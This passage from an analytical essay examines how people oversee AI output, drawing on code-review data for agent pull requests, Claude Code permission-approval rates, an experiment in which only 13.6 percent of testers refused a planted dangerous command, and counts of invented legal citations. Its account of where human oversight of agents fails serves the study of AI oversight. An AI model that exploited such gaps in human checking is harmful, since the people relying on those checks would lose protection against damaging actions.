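| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
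| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22 percent and the number of words by 28 percent. Over time, the approval rate rose for 52 percent of reviewers and fell for 28 percent. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut back most on comments, with a correlation of −0.556. Those whose rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote slightly more than before.

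Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review, which would fit the rise in the median wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have fallen into the habit of approving code without looking closely ("reflexive habituation"). The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, because they would expect reviewers who had only gained justified trust to keep inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

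That expectation conflicts with both the inspection game and Lijo's model of checking, in which a person who correctly learns that errors have become rarer checks less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. If the later code had fewer faults, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everybody still read every line. The correlation of −0.556 could therefore reflect either habit or better code.

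Other comparisons in the paper make some explanations less likely. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The AI agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. A statistical model also linked approvals to how many reviews a person had done rather than to the date, which seems to make a general improvement in AI a less likely explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each person's later reviews also have later dates and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Some reviewers may also have learned to give the agents better instructions, which would have improved the code itself.

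The study did not measure whether the code improved or whether more faults got through. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in approvals would have been rational if the agents had improved, which is possible because their developers updated them during 2025.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can run commands on a programmer's computer, where a mistake may delete files or publish private data. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, though users could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

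Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data are consistent with that, but they don't show whether people were watching during the turns they didn't interrupt. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start, so the comparison may exaggerate how much any one person changes.

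Anthropic's own staff are the clearest example of less supervision coinciding with better results. They intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected 39 percent of the plans. Users have good reason to object to a plan, because changing it early saves work later, and some probably rejected plans that contained no error but weren't what they wanted.

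A perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

Testers who weren't working on their own projects had less to lose than ordinary users, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, every tester faced a command that should have been refused, so the test measures how often people catch bad commands, which approval rates can't measure. In the running example, users have to catch about 22 percent of errors to make low effort unprofitable, so a catch rate of 13.6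 percent would be too low. But a dangerous command is a different kind of error from a wrong answer, and the 22 percent depends on invented figures.

On August 14, 2026, the automated check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who accept this default leave most of the checking to software made by the same company as the agent. Any later fall in manual approvals will therefore be partly due to the new default rather than to greater trust in the agent.

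### Why people miss errors when they look

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. So could a reasonable belief that a long run of safe commands made a dangerous one less likely. But 50 safe commands in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 6 percent of commands are dangerous, and a single dangerous command could wipe a disk. The testers who had seen the most requests may also have been those who clicked through them fastest.

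Even people who are looking for errors tend to miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors described this low-prevalence effect in visual searches in 2005. If it extends to reading AI output, the value of a check can fall faster than the error rate.

Suppose users who check catch 90 percent of errors when 10 percent of answers are wrong, but only 60 percent when 2 percent are wrong. On average, a hundred checks uncover nine errors in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Errors are one-fifth as common in the second case, but the average benefit of a check falls by a factor of 7.5, from $4.50 to 60 cents, which is less than the $1 a check costs. Users would also have to check 37 percent of answers instead of 22 percent to deter low effort.

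Anthropic's experiment doesn't test the low-prevalence effect directly, because it didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared. It also can't distinguish testers who read the command and misjudged it from those who never read it. The two groups need different remedies. Quicker checks help people who skip them, but people who look and still miss an error need the error to be easier to see.

### Invented citations in court

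Courts provide one of the few running counts of AI errors that users failed to catch. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI made up material, usually false citations. The database doesn't cover filings whose errors nobody noticed.

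A database of AI hallucinations in legal filings contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of cases per quarter has fallen during the year.

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to November 23 | 117 |

The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports a worldwide fall in both the second and third quarters.

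The fall doesn't seem to come from lawyers giving up AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students and graduates working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Either AI invents fewer cases or people catch more of the invented ones before filing. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The database can't confirm this, because it doesn't record how many filings used AI or how many false citations people removed before filing.

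If Charlotin is right, the trend is some evidence against the simplest version of the running example. In that version, users are identical, and when accuracy becomes cheaper, the error rate stays at 2 percent while users check less, so more errors should reach the courts. Versions in which users differ, or in which some errors come to light without the user checking, can explain a fall. The second fits court filings especially well, because the opposing lawyer gains by exposing a false citation.

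Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. They may have as much to lose as a client with a lawyer, but looking up a case is harder for someone who has never done it. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools that make it easier to check AI output against court records.

A fall in invented cases may also hide other mistakes. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking up the citation, but it takes longer to discover that an AI has misdescribed a real one. If misdescriptions replace invented cases, the database could record fewer errors even as more go uncaught.

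### Experiments that vary quality or stakes

Experiments can show what people would do if errors had worse consequences or AI were less accurate, which usage logs can't, although several of the best-known experiments began before today's systems existed. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake. This supports the inspection game's account of how users behave, at least in a setting where they can see both the effort and the stakes.

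Accuracy is harder to see. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested management consultants with and without an AI system. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had it were 25 percent faster than those who didn't. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

The consultants may have trusted the AI too much on the harder task. But Lijo points out that they may have known the risk and cared little, because a mistake in an experiment has milder consequences than a mistake with a real client. The published data don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the consultants' checking didn't make up for the AI's lower accuracy.

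Checks on professional work can take a long time, which gives people a good reason to skip some. OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on real professional tasks, includes figures for a workflow in which an expert reviews every AI output. Lijo calculates from them that review time alone would limit the speedup from GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to 3.6 times. A review therefore takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. Clicking on a link or approving a command takes far less time, so even a high rate of clicks or approvals would be weak evidence of how often people do a full review.

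### What the figures reveal about the inspection game

Some of the evidence is consistent with users adjusting their checking to the risk. Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent became more successful, and people in the 2023 experiment responded to the stakes. The low catch rates in the permission experiment are harder to explain this way, unless the testers thought nothing they approved could do harm.

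Free-riding could explain much of the same behaviour. A programmer may approve a pull request quickly because automated tests have already run or a colleague will look at it next. A reader may assume that somebody else would have reported a false search summary. The logs don't record whether people expected another check, so we can't tell from them how much of the lack of checking is due to free-riding and how much to habit. Even when the same people check less over time, as in code review, the cause could be free-riding, habit or better AI.

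There is even less evidence about the developer's side of the game. Pew's researchers didn't measure whether Google's summaries became less accurate when few people opened the sources, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the code. In the two-effort version of the game, the checking rate should change when there is a change in what a developer saves by low effort or loses when caught. These studies don't link checking to either amount, so they don't test this central prediction.

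The permission requests do offer one example of a developer responding to users who don't check, though the response goes in the opposite direction from the running example. Anthropic found that people were approving dangerous commands and added its own check, which it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for. It had reasons to do this that don't depend on how carefully users check. Users soon notice a deleted database whether or not they read the command, and an agent that doesn't wait for permission can do more work, which makes the product more attractive. A developer has neither reason to prevent a plausible but false sentence in a summary.
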